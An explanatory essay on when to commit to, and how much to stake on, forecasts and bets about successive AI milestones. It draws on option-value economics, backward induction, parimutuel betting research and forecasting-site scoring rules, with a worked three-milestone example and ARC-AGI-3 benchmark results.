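# When to commit, and how much to stake, on forecasts and bets about several AI milestones

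## Milestones, forecasts and bets: the basic terms

People who follow artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, such as an AI system reaching a certain score on a test by the end of next year, or a certain share of firms using AI agents by 2028. Some publish these probabilities in essays and reports or on websites that score them. Others bet money on them. Someone who expects several such events, one after another, has to decide when to commit to each forecast or bet, and how much to stake on it while the others are still open. These decisions are connected because whether an early event happens on time is evidence about the later ones, and money tied up in a three-year bet can't be used for another bet next month.

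A *milestone* is a stated AI capability or effect that either has or has not occurred by a given date. *Resolution* is the official decision on whether it occurred. Forecasting sites then score the forecasts, and the losers of bets pay the winners. A *commitment* is a forecast or stake that its maker cannot withdraw or change without penalty.

Timing matters because the evidence about AI can change within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals an AI system has to work out by playing. When it launched in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the like-for-like version of the test (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Anyone who had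 bet in March that no system would pass 50% that year had lost by early September. OpenAI has since launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cover professional, legal and coding work, not ARC-AGI-3.

### What makes a milestone bettable

Two people can bet on a milestone only if they agree on a criterion, a deadline and a judge.

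The criterion usually takes the most work. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, very roughly a system that can do whatever a person can). Technical quantities can be ambiguous too. Computing power per dollar, for example, depends on the numerical precision used and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Question writers can leave a term loose and accept that forecasters will be answering slightly different questions, or they can put a lot of effort into defining it. Sempere finds neither option great. A bundle of overlapping questions can capture a fuzzy concept better than any one of them, but it takes more work and is somewhat tedious.

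The outcome of a bet on ARC-AGI-3 can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and governs what it can carry from one turn to the next. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came from the minimal Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's model so that scores can be compared fairly. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for it. A bet that "an AI system will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" would therefore have been won under the second harness but remained undecided under the Standard one. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (TNW, 2026) reports that the most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different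 harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a warning. A judge relying on press reports that week could easily have ruled on the wrong number. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, and a careful bettor would write down which one counts.

A bet needs a deadline, such as "by 31 December 2028", because someone who bets that "AI will eventually do most office work" can never lose. Even with a deadline, some of the outcomes people care about most are hard to bet on, because by the time they resolve nobody can collect the winnings, or nobody cares to. Sempere gives the example of a question on whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. He also notes that a question such as "will we get unimaginable wealth?" biases people towards answering no, because a prize is worth less to them if they have just become unimaginably rich. People can bet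 on a nearer proxy instead, but some views of AI offer few proxies. Public conversations about AI risk hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in late 2021 did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets. Sempere's explanation is that some positions make no strong claims about the short term, so the people who hold them have nothing to bet on until very late.

The choice of judge matters because bets pay according to the judge's ruling, which can differ from common sense. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes how the two largest exchanges decide outcomes. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events met the criterion. Polymarket refers disputed questions to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on a vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote,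 and the true answer is the natural one to converge on.

This works most of the time. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations declined to call a suit, and the voters ruled no. Over the following months, as he kept wearing borderline outfits, journalists began to use the word. Because the criterion was media consensus, which had shifted, the voters switched sides several times before settling on no. The same could happen to a question that resolves when "credible reporting" agrees that some company has built AGI. In a worse case, holders of YES contracts on a US–Ukraine minerals deal waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the system with requests to resolve in their favour. According to Astral Codex Ten, this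 is the only case in which the system broke down rather than producing a ruling that reasonable people disliked.

A bettor should therefore estimate the probability that the judge will rule yes, which may differ from the probability that the event will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance, but sees a 5% risk that the judge would miss it if it happened and a 2% risk that the judge would declare it if it had not. The chance of a yes ruling is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.02, or 57.8%. The difference of about two points matters because bettors often work with margins of ten points or fewer.

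### Forecasts, bets and where people make them

Publishing a forecast puts the forecaster's reputation or score at risk. On a forecasting site, forecasters can usually change their number at any time until the question closes, though the record keeps the earlier numbers. The sites use scoring rules designed so that people do best, on average, by entering what they believe. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not), where lower is better. A forecaster who believes 60% and enters 60% expects a score of 0.24, while entering 90% to look bold raises the expected score to 0.33. A forecast printed in an essay is more of a commitment, because readers will remember the original even if the author publishes a correction.

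A bet puts money at risk, and revising it can cost money. Someone who buys a contract on an exchange for $0.50 and then changes their mind can sell only at the current price. If that has dropped to $0.30, they lose $0.20 per contract. A bet between two people is even harder to leave, since neither can withdraw without the other's consent. A bet also reveals less than a forecast about what the person believes. Someone who buys at $0.50 might think the event is 55% or 95% likely, and only the size of their stake gives a hint.

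There are four main kinds of venue:

- Forecasting sites, such as Metaculus, collect probabilities from many people, combine them and score them, with no stake.
- Play-money markets, such as Manifold, let users trade contracts in a currency that has no cash value, so that a price forms but nobody can lose their savings.
- Real-money exchanges, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, let strangers trade contracts that pay out in dollars or their equivalent.
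- A *private bet* is one that named people agree directly with each other, with no exchange and no quoted price.

Monthly volume on the exchanges has grown from millions of dollars to billions, but most of the growth is unrelated to AI. Astral Codex Ten puts sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. It names whether scaling (building ever larger models) will lead all the way to AGI as one of the questions most worth pricing, but notes that many such questions are long-dated, conditional or hard to resolve. A forecaster with opinions about AI in 2029 may well find no market to trade in.

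### Price, odds, edge and bankroll

The *price* of a milestone is the current cost of a contract that pays $1 if the milestone occurs and nothing if it does not. A price of $0.35 corresponds to a probability of 35%, in the sense that a buyer who gave the milestone that probability would expect to break even.

Private bettors more often use odds. At "3 to 1 against", a person who backs the milestone with $100 wins $300 if it occurs and loses the $100 if it does not. The equivalent contract price is the backer's stake divided by the sum of both stakes: 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25. The backer has in effect bought 400 contracts at $0.25 each, and the person on the other side has bought 400 of the opposite contract at $0.75 each.

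*Edge* is the forecaster's probability *p* minus the price *q*, and it equals the expected profit on one contract. The buyer gains 1 − *q* with probability *p* and loses *q* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected profit is *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*. A negative edge is a reason to consider the other side of the bet. On a real exchange, fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the kind of judging risk worked out above all reduce the edge.

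A forecaster's edge over a market depends on how accurate the forecaster's own probability is. In early 2026 traders had put about $6 million into a Polymarket question on whether Iran's supreme leader would soon lose power, and Astral Codex Ten wrote that the several thousand people involved had probably reached the best estimate possible with existing knowledge. If a forecaster disagrees with a market like that by ten percentage points, the forecaster is at least as likely to be wrong as the market. A thinly traded market on an obscure benchmark deserves less deference. In both cases the price is evidence, and a sensible forecaster takes it into account before calculating the remaining edge.

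The *bankroll* is the total money the forecaster has set aside for betting. The forecaster decides how large a bet should be relative to the bankroll. The best-known rule is to bet the Kelly stake, which is the share of the bankroll that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

### The running example

In this example, a forecaster has a bankroll of $10,000 and opinions on three milestones, A, B and C. All the numbers are illustrative. Each probability is the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a yes ruling, after taking the market odds into account.

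| Milestone | Deadline | Forecaster's probability | Price | Edge | Probability if the milestone before it occurs | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | End of year 1 | 60% | $0.50 | $0.10 | – | – |
| B | End of year 2 | 45% | $0.35 | $0.10 | 65% | 15% |
| C | End of year 3 | 30% | $0.22 | $0.08 | 60% | about 5.5% |

A milestone "occurs" if it happens by its own deadline. B still has a 15% chance if A misses its deadline, because A may arrive late or B may not need it. C depends on A only through B, so once the forecaster knows whether B occurred, the result of A doesn't change the forecast for C. Real milestones are seldom this simple, because a shared cause, such as the general pace of AI progress, can affect all of them.

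The last two columns have to agree with the overall probabilities. For B, the forecaster expects A to occur with probability 60% and to fail with probability 40%, so

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.39 + 0.06 = 0.45.

For C, B occurs with probability 45% and fails with probability 55%, so

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.055 = 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30.

(The exact figure for the last conditional is 3/55, or 5.45%, which makes the total exactly 30%.)

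### Why expected future belief equals present belief

The check on B also describes how the forecast will change when A resolves at the end of year 1. The forecaster's probability for B will almost certainly move from 45%, rising to 65% if A occurs or falling to 15% if it fails. The average of those two values, weighted by the forecaster's probability of each, is exactly 45%. The same holds for C, which A affects indirectly. C goes to about 41% if A occurs and about 14% if it fails, and 0.60 × 41 + 0.40 × 14 is 30, allowing for rounding.

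A coherent forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and they update on news accordingly. Such a forecaster's expected future probability for an event equals their present one. A forecaster who expects their probability to rise or fall on average has information they aren't using. Suppose a forecaster gives B 45% today but expects to be at 55%, on average, next month. Today they would sell a contract that pays $1 if B happens for $0.46, and next month they would be willing to buy it back for about $0.55 on average. They can avoid this expected loss by moving to 55% now.

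The rule applies to the average movement, so a forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose milestone A has a 60% chance of arriving during the year, and its chance of arriving in the second half, if it has not arrived in the first, is the same as its chance in the first half. Each of those chances is then about 37%. By midsummer, there is a 37% chance that A has happened and the forecaster's probability is 100%, and a 63% chance that A has not happened and the probability has fallen to 37%. The average is still 60%. In most such years, though, the forecaster will gradually lower the probability during the first half, and this is not a sign of error. A forecaster has more reason to worry if the surprises are in the same direction across many unrelated questions.

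The rule also doesn't apply to the market price. The forecaster expects a contract on A to be worth $0.60 on average at resolution, and it costs $0.50 today. The expected rise of $0.10 is the forecaster's edge.

It is less clear how well AI forecasters can follow this rule. The rule assumes that they have already given some probability to whatever turns out to be true. Sempere suspects that this assumption often fails for AI, citing the rise of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, which most observers did not foresee. A forecaster who encounters a possibility they had not considered has to revise their set of possibilities, and the arithmetic above doesn't guarantee that the new probabilities will average out to the old ones.

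## What a bettor gains or loses by waiting

In the running example, buying a contract on B today has an expected profit of $0.10. The forecaster could instead keep the money until A resolves, when their probability for B will move to either 65% or 15%. The two plans can differ in value because someone who waits can respond differently to good and bad news.

The *value of waiting* is the expected gain from deciding later with more information, minus the expected loss from delay. The gain comes from avoiding bets that the forecaster would have regretted. The loss comes from prices that rise, or offers that disappear, in the meantime. If the loss is larger, the value of waiting is negative. (The figures below leave out the interest lost while money sits in a bet.)

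### Forests and factories

Economists developed the theory for decisions about land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry studied whether to preserve a natural area or develop it. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, when they will know more about its value as wild land. Preserving it now therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher named *quasi-option value*.

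The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest. Preserving the forest yields 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Developing it after a delay yields 140 in either case. A planner who waits to find out can therefore get 320 or 140, rather than the 320 or 60 that would come from committing today to preserve the forest forever.

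Businesses face a similar choice when they invest. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has a 50% chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650. That plan is worth 0.5 × 850 / 1.10, or about $386 today, so the firm should wait even though building now is profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because losing a year of sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

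In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) asked how far a project's value should rise above its cost before a firm commits, if that value fluctuates randomly. If the cost is *F* and the opportunity never expires, the firm should invest once the value reaches *εF*/(*ε* − 1). *ε* is the positive solution of ½*σ*²*ε*(*ε* − 1) + *αε* = *r*, where *σ*² is the yearly variance of the project's growth, *α* its average growth rate and *r* the interest rate. With a variance of 0.02 (typical movements of about 14% a year), no growth on average and interest at 2%, *ε* is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The published version (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports that waiting until the project is worth twice its cost is optimal for reasonable parameter values.

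These results depend on three conditions, and bets on AI milestones don't always meet them.

Waiting has value only if the commitment is hard to reverse. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if a firm could always recover its investment. A private bet is close to irreversible, but the buyer of an exchange contract can usually sell it.

Postponing is also valuable only if the decision maker expects to learn by waiting, as Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the running example, A's result is due on a known date and is strong evidence about B. Someone whose view of AI leads to no predictions about the next few years has much less to gain by waiting.

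Finally, waiting only helps if the opportunity is still there afterward. Pindyck notes that a firm may not be able to wait if it expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one, or if its patent or mineral lease is about to expire. People betting on AI can lose an opportunity just as quickly. By early September 2026, it was too late to bet on whether a system would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3 that year. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a constant risk of losing the opportunity has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Adding a 10% yearly risk to the example above raises *ε* from 2 to 4, and the firm should then invest when the project is worth only 1.33 times its cost.

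The two-to-one ratio is a poor guide for bettors, though, even when all three conditions hold. Pindyck's factory still costs $800 after the price of widgets rises, but a contract on B will probably cost more after A succeeds, because other traders read the same news.

### What the delay is worth, exactly

Option value has several definitions that are easy to confuse. Fisher argued that the environmental definition was equivalent to the one used for business investment, which is associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. According to *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), later work showed that they differ.

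Traeger separates two benefits of postponing. *Simple option value* is what a person gains from being able to act next year instead of never, if they learn nothing in between. *Quasi-option value* is the additional gain from learning before they choose. Acting now is better only if its expected profit exceeds the sum of the two. The *Dixit–Pindyck option value* is the expected result for someone who is free to wait, minus the expected result for someone who must act now or never. It can't be negative, because someone who is free to wait doesn't have to.

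In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, so acting now has an expected profit of 1. Let *β* be today's value of a payment of 1 next year. Postponing without learning the payoff is worth *β*, the simple option value, because it is the same project a year later. Postponing and learning the payoff before investing is worth 1.5*β*, because the investor goes ahead only in the good case and has a 50% chance of making 3. The extra 0.5*β* is the quasi-option value. Waiting is better if 1.5*β* is more than 1, which means *β* must be above two thirds.

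### Three possible prices for B

Whether the forecaster should wait for A's result depends mostly on what the price of B does when the result comes out.

Suppose the price stays at $0.35. If A occurs, the forecaster's probability for B is 65%, and buying a yes contract has an expected profit of $0.30. If A fails, the probability is 15%. The forecaster then buys a no contract, which pays $1 if B does not occur, for $0.65. It has an 85% chance of paying, so the expected profit is $0.20. Before A resolves, waiting is worth

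0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 = $0.26,

compared with $0.10 for buying now and holding. The extra $0.16 comes entirely from the case where A fails. Half of it is the loss the forecaster avoids by not holding a yes contract, and the other half is the profit on the no contract. If no one will sell them a no contract, waiting is worth $0.18. If A's failure lowered the probability of B only to 40%, the forecaster would buy yes in both cases, and the news would be worth nothing to them. Information has value for a bettor only if it could change the bet.

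Now suppose the price always stays $0.10 below the forecaster's belief, so it goes to $0.55 if A occurs and to $0.05 if it doesn't. The forecaster buys yes with an edge of $0.10 in either case, so waiting is worth the same as buying now.

In the last case, other traders adopt the forecaster's view after A's result, and the price moves to $0.65 or $0.15. The forecaster no longer has an edge and has lost the $0.10 by waiting.

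| Price of B if A occurs | Price of B if A fails | Expected profit from waiting | Quasi-option value | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.35 | $0.35 | $0.26 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| $0.55 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.65 | $0.15 | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

Waiting therefore pays only when the forecaster will learn something that the price will not reflect. A forecaster who is unsure which case applies can weigh the first against the last. If the old price is still available after A resolves with probability *s*, and the price otherwise moves all the way to the forecaster's belief, waiting is worth $0.26*s*, which is more than $0.10 when *s* is above about 38%.

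A contract on A costs $0.50, so traders as a group treat success and failure as about equally likely. If they are consistent, the prices they expect for B after A succeeds and after A fails should average $0.35, which is what B costs today. The prices in the middle row average $0.30, so they don't fit. Prices of $0.60 and $0.10 do, but with those prices waiting earns only $0.05. By waiting, the forecaster loses half of the edge, because that half came from giving A a 60% chance when the market gave it 50%, and that disagreement ends when A resolves.

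Among the consistent pairs, waiting beats buying now only if B's price would be below $0.51 after A succeeds, which means it would be above $0.19 after A fails. A's result would then move the market price of B by less than 32 percentage points, while the forecaster thinks it should move B by 50.

The price can be slow to reflect news in a market with few traders, or when the news is easy to misread. For example, there was confusion over harnesses when GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores came out, and a forecaster who knew the difference between them may have understood the result better than the traders setting prices that week. In a busy market with a clearly worded question, it is safer to assume the price will reflect the news within hours.

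### Buying now and selling later

The comparison so far assumes that a bet made now is final. On an exchange, the forecaster can buy a yes contract on B today for $0.35 and sell it if A fails. If the price hasn't changed and there are no trading costs, they get their $0.35 back and can put it towards a no contract on B, with an expected profit of $0.20. If A occurs, they keep the yes contract, with an expected profit of $0.30. The plan's overall expected profit is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20, or $0.26, the same as waiting, so waiting has no advantage under these assumptions.

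*Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) describes the choice between investing now and waiting in terms of two options. A firm that can invest later holds a call option, a right to buy, which it gives up by investing now. A firm that can resell what it has bought acquires a put option, a right to sell. The call option is a reason to wait and the put option is a reason to act, as Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) had also found in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*. In Dixit and Pindyck's account, the reason to wait comes from the chance to act later, and irreversibility only removes the put option that would have offset it.

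When an investment is completely reversible, the decision to make it no longer depends on the distant future. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) gives the rule for this case, which is to invest while a project's current net cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the investment and to disinvest when it does not. Similarly, a bettor who can trade freely would hold whichever contract looks underpriced today and check again tomorrow.

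If trading is free, buying before A resolves is better than waiting by exactly the amount that the forecaster expects the price to rise. Once A resolves, someone who bought early and someone who waited can both switch to whichever contract is then the better buy, so their results differ only by the change in price since the early purchase. In the first two rows of the table the expected rise is zero, so the plans are equally good. In the last row the forecaster expects an average price of $0.45, so buying now is better by $0.10.

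A bettor can therefore also profit from a change of opinion before the milestone resolves. *Timing the Market*, a short forum post, points out that a trader who buys into hype and sells at the peak might do better than one who foresaw the outcome much earlier.

Trading costs bring back part of the advantage of waiting. Suppose each purchase or sale costs $0.02 per contract, in fees and in the gap between buying and selling prices, and the price of B doesn't change. The forecaster who waits makes one trade and expects $0.26 − $0.02 = $0.24. The forecaster who buys now makes one trade for certain and has a 40% chance of making two more, to sell the yes contract and buy a no contract. That is 1.8 trades on average, at a cost of $0.036, which leaves about $0.22. Waiting is ahead by only $0.016, so a forecaster who expects the price to rise by $0.02 before A resolves should buy now. If selling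 cost $0.20 or more per contract, the forecaster would do no better by selling after A failed than by holding on, and the bet would be about as final as a private one.

Costs may also be highest when the forecaster most wants to sell. Dixit and Pindyck mention a steel company that wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed and nobody else will pay much for one. Similarly, if A fails, many holders of B will try to sell at once, and a thin market may have few buyers near the last quoted price. A forecaster who plans to sell after bad news should use a pessimistic selling price in the calculation.

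### Working backward from the last decision

B has only one important piece of news ahead of it, so the forecaster can compare two plans directly. C has two, A's result and then B's, and each adds another chance to act or wait. Mathematicians call the problem of choosing when to take a final step *optimal stopping*. The usual way to solve it is *backward induction*, which starts with the last decision:

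1. List the dates on which the forecaster can decide, and what they might know on each.
2. For the last date, find the best action in each situation and write down its expected profit.
3. Go back one date. In each situation, work out the expected profit from waiting by averaging the figures from the later date, with an allowance for the chance that the offer disappears. Compare that with acting at once, and write down the larger figure.
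4. Repeat until today.

The order matters because the value of waiting today depends on how well the forecaster will choose later. Suppose the price of C stays at $0.22 for as long as the offer lasts. Each year the offer has a 55% chance of lasting until the next decision, and if it disappears the forecaster earns nothing. The forecaster will make one irreversible bet of one contract, yes or no.

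The last decision comes at the end of year 2, when the forecaster knows whether B occurred. If it did, C has a 60% chance and a yes contract has an expected profit of $0.38. If it did not, C has about a 5.5% chance and a no contract has an expected profit of about $0.165.

At the end of year 1 the forecaster knows only A's result. If A occurred, B has a 65% chance, so waiting is worth

0.55 × (0.65 × 0.38 + 0.35 × 0.165) = $0.168.

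C's own probability is then about 41%, and buying yes at once is worth $0.189, so the forecaster should buy. If A failed, waiting is worth

0.55 × (0.15 × 0.38 + 0.85 × 0.165) = $0.109.

Buying no at once is worth only $0.084, so the forecaster should wait for B.

Today, waiting is worth 0.55 × (0.60 × 0.189 + 0.40 × 0.109), or about $0.086, while buying yes now is worth $0.08. So the best plan is to do nothing now, buy yes if A occurs, and wait for B's result if A fails.

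The margin is narrow, however. If the offer had a 50% chance of lasting each year, waiting would be worth less than $0.077 today, and the forecaster should buy now. If the offer were certain to last, the forecaster should wait for B whatever happened to A, and would expect to make about $0.26. The method gives an exact answer, but it depends on guesses about how long the offer will last and, more generally, about later prices.

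McDonald and Siegel use the same method for an opportunity that expires on a known date. On the last day, a firm should invest if the project is worth more than it costs. The firm can then work backward to find the minimum project value that justifies investing on each earlier date. A bettor can similarly work out the highest price worth paying on each date, and then only has to compare it with the price on offer.

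### When other bettors can see the bet

A bet can also change what other people do. *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studied this at racetracks where all the money goes into one pool. The track takes a share and divides the rest among those who backed the winner, in proportion to their stakes. Everyone who backed the same horse gets the same final odds, no matter when they bet, and nobody can cancel. In one set of data, about half the money arrived in the last three minutes before the race, and earlier research had found that late bets were better informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen wanted to explain why so much money arrived much earlier.

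The model has two horses. Some people bet for fun, which may let informed bettors, who choose when to bet, make a profit.

In one version, a few large bettors all know that one horse is a better bet than its odds suggest. Each dollar one of them bets on the horse reduces the payout per dollar for the others, much as extra output from one firm lowers the price for its competitors. Whoever bets first takes some of the profit and leaves less for the rest. None of them knows anything the others don't, so they have no reason to wait. In equilibrium, all of them, or all but one, bet in the first period.

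In the other version, there are many bettors, each with a private clue about the race and too small to affect the odds alone. If early bets on a horse revealed good news about it, others would back it too, and the early bettors' payout would fall. People who waited would get the information from those early bets. Working backward from the last period, Ottaviani and Sørensen find an equilibrium in which every informed bettor waits until the end. It is the only equilibrium if the two horses' prospects are symmetric.

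Small bettors have this reason to wait only in a pool, where a later bet can worsen the odds on an earlier one. Suppose a pool on B has $350 on yes and $650 on no, and the track takes no share. The forecaster adds $10 to yes, and others notice and add $290. The pool now has $650 on each side, so each dollar on yes pays $2 if B occurs. At a probability of 45%, the forecaster expects to get back $0.90 per dollar. If they had bought contracts at $0.35 instead, each dollar would pay $2.86 if B occurred, regardless of later bets, and they would expect to get back about $1.29. If later buyers raised the price, the forecaster could also sell at a profit.

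Exchange contracts and private bets fix the price when the bettor buys, so a small bettor who can buy the whole stake at once has no reason to wait just to hide what they know. Bettors who share the same information still have reason to act before each other. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research on continuous financial markets in which competing traders with the same information trade almost immediately. If a forecaster's edge on B comes from a benchmark score that anyone can look up, that edge may be gone by the end of the day.

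Secrecy still matters to someone who wants to buy more than is on offer at the current price. The first purchase can raise the price of the next, and other traders may take it as a sign that the buyer knows something they don't. In a classic model that Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite, a single informed trader spreads purchases over time so that they blend in with everyone else's. A forecaster who has worked out something new about B can do the same, but someone else may work it out in the meantime.

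Bettors have another reason to bet early in many AI markets, which is that the closing time is uncertain. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, small bettors can all wait until the end because they know when betting closes. If they don't know, some of them bet earlier. A market on whether an AI milestone will occur by a certain date can in effect close on any day before then, because once a company announces a qualifying result, nobody will sell a yes contract cheaply.

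## When to publish a forecast and when to revise it

Someone who waits to place a bet may get a worse price. A forecaster doesn't face that risk, so the best time to publish a forecast depends on how it is scored, if at all, and on who needs it.

Some contests accept one forecast per question, which the forecaster can't change. Most forecasting sites allow revisions and score each forecast for as long as it stands. Many of the best-known AI forecasts appear in essays and blog posts, which have no formal scoring.

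### A single final forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and enters *x* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

The last term is zero if the forecaster enters the probability they believe, so an honest forecast has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). Sempere and Lawsen (2021) also derive this result in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. The expected score is worst at 50%, where the outcome is most uncertain.

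In the running example, a final forecast of 45% on B has an expected score of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. If the forecaster waits for A's result and then enters 65% or 15%, the expected score is

0.60 × (0.65 × 0.35) + 0.40 × (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.1875.

The improvement of 0.06 is the variance of the forecaster's later belief, which is its average squared distance from today's 45%:

0.60 × (0.65 − 0.45)² + 0.40 × (0.15 − 0.45)² = 0.06.

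Likewise, any news is worth more when it could change the forecast more. Waiting for A's result lowers the expected score for C only from 0.21 to about 0.19, while waiting for B's result lowers it to about 0.14, because B's result is much stronger evidence about C.

In a one-shot contest, a forecaster should enter as late as the rules allow. Someone who could wait until B resolved would get a perfect score of zero, but their forecast would give nobody new information. Metaculus considers one-off scoring suitable for events where everyone predicts at the same time, which removes the advantage of going last.

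A forecaster can also improve an average Brier score by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone whose average is *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question with a probability between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecaster with an average of 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75, would therefore skip questions between 25% and 75%. They would skip B today, at 45%, and also if A occurred, at 65%. They would forecast B only if A failed. Their record would look good, but it would contain no forecast for B if A occurred, which is when B is most likely.

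### Forecasts scored over their whole life

A time-averaged score is the average of a forecaster's scores over the time a question is open. Suppose a question on B is open for two years and resolves at the end. A forecaster who enters 45% today and updates when A resolves after one year expects a score of 0.2475 for the first year and 0.1875 for the second, an average of 0.2175.

If the site averaged only over days with a forecast, someone who made no forecast for the first year would still do better, at 0.1875. If it instead filled the empty days with a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, that person would expect a score of about 0.219 and would gain nothing by waiting.

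Metaculus does something similar, although it uses a score based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its Baseline score gives 0 to a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question and 100 to a perfect forecast. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets out the current rules:

- The score is an average over every instant from the question's opening to its scheduled closing date.
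- The forecaster scores 0 for any time before their first forecast.
- A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, so a number left for an hour counts for 1/24 as much as one left for a day.
- Coverage is the share of the question's lifetime during which the forecaster had a forecast standing.

Under these rules, the forecaster can expect about 10.1 Baseline points on B by entering 45% today and updating after A resolves, or about 9.8 by waiting until then. The difference is small because 45% is close to 50%. Metaculus also has a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. If everyone else stayed at 35% for the first year, entering 45% today would add about one point to the expected Peer score.

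Forecasters may still want to wait so that they can copy others. Metaculus finds that its Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, beats most individuals. Metaculus therefore hides the Community Prediction on many tournament questions during an opening period, which can count for half or even all of a forecaster's coverage.

Another site, GJ Open, handles empty days differently. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it averages Brier scores only over days with an active forecast. For its leaderboards, it takes the difference from the crowd's median score and multiplies it by the share of days on which the forecaster took part. A good forecaster who arrives late thus gets less credit. Forecasters can't withdraw, so nobody can delete a forecast that is going badly. (GJ Open adds up the squared errors for both yes and no, so its scores are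 twice those given here.)

Time-averaging rewards people who keep their forecasts up to date, which takes work. Metaculus acknowledges that someone with good judgement may score badly because they forgot to update. The term (*x* − *p*)² in the formula above is the amount an outdated forecast adds to the expected Brier score. A forecast 2 percentage points away from the forecaster's current belief adds 0.0004, while one 20 points away adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. A forecaster with little time should therefore make large revisions first and leave small ones for later.

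A probability can change a lot without any news. For example, A's probability falls from 60% to 37% by midsummer because A hasn't happened yet. Leaving the forecast at 60% would then add about 0.054 to the expected score, almost as much as ignoring A's result would add to the expected score for B.

### What an early forecast is worth to its readers

The forecast with the best expected score may arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a firm must decide this month whether to spend $40,000 preparing for B, and the preparation will be worth $100,000 if B occurs and nothing otherwise. If the firm relies on the market price of $0.35, it won't prepare. If it trusts the forecaster's 45%, it will prepare, with an expected gain of $5,000. The forecaster could publish a more accurate forecast after A resolves, but that would be too late for the firm's decision.

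Sempere argues that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a specific decision, and that AI forecasting has rarely worked this way. Metaculus says it uses time-averaging for a related reason, to encourage updates so that readers get accurate forecasts in real time.

Someone who publishes a forecast that won't be formally scored mainly risks looking wrong or inconsistent. One solution is to publish the planned revisions with the forecast, such as "45% now, 65% if A occurs by the end of year 1, and 15% if it does not." Readers can use the 45% immediately, and if the forecast later drops to 15%, they can check that the forecaster is following the original reasoning.

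### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

In late 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, later analysed the forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

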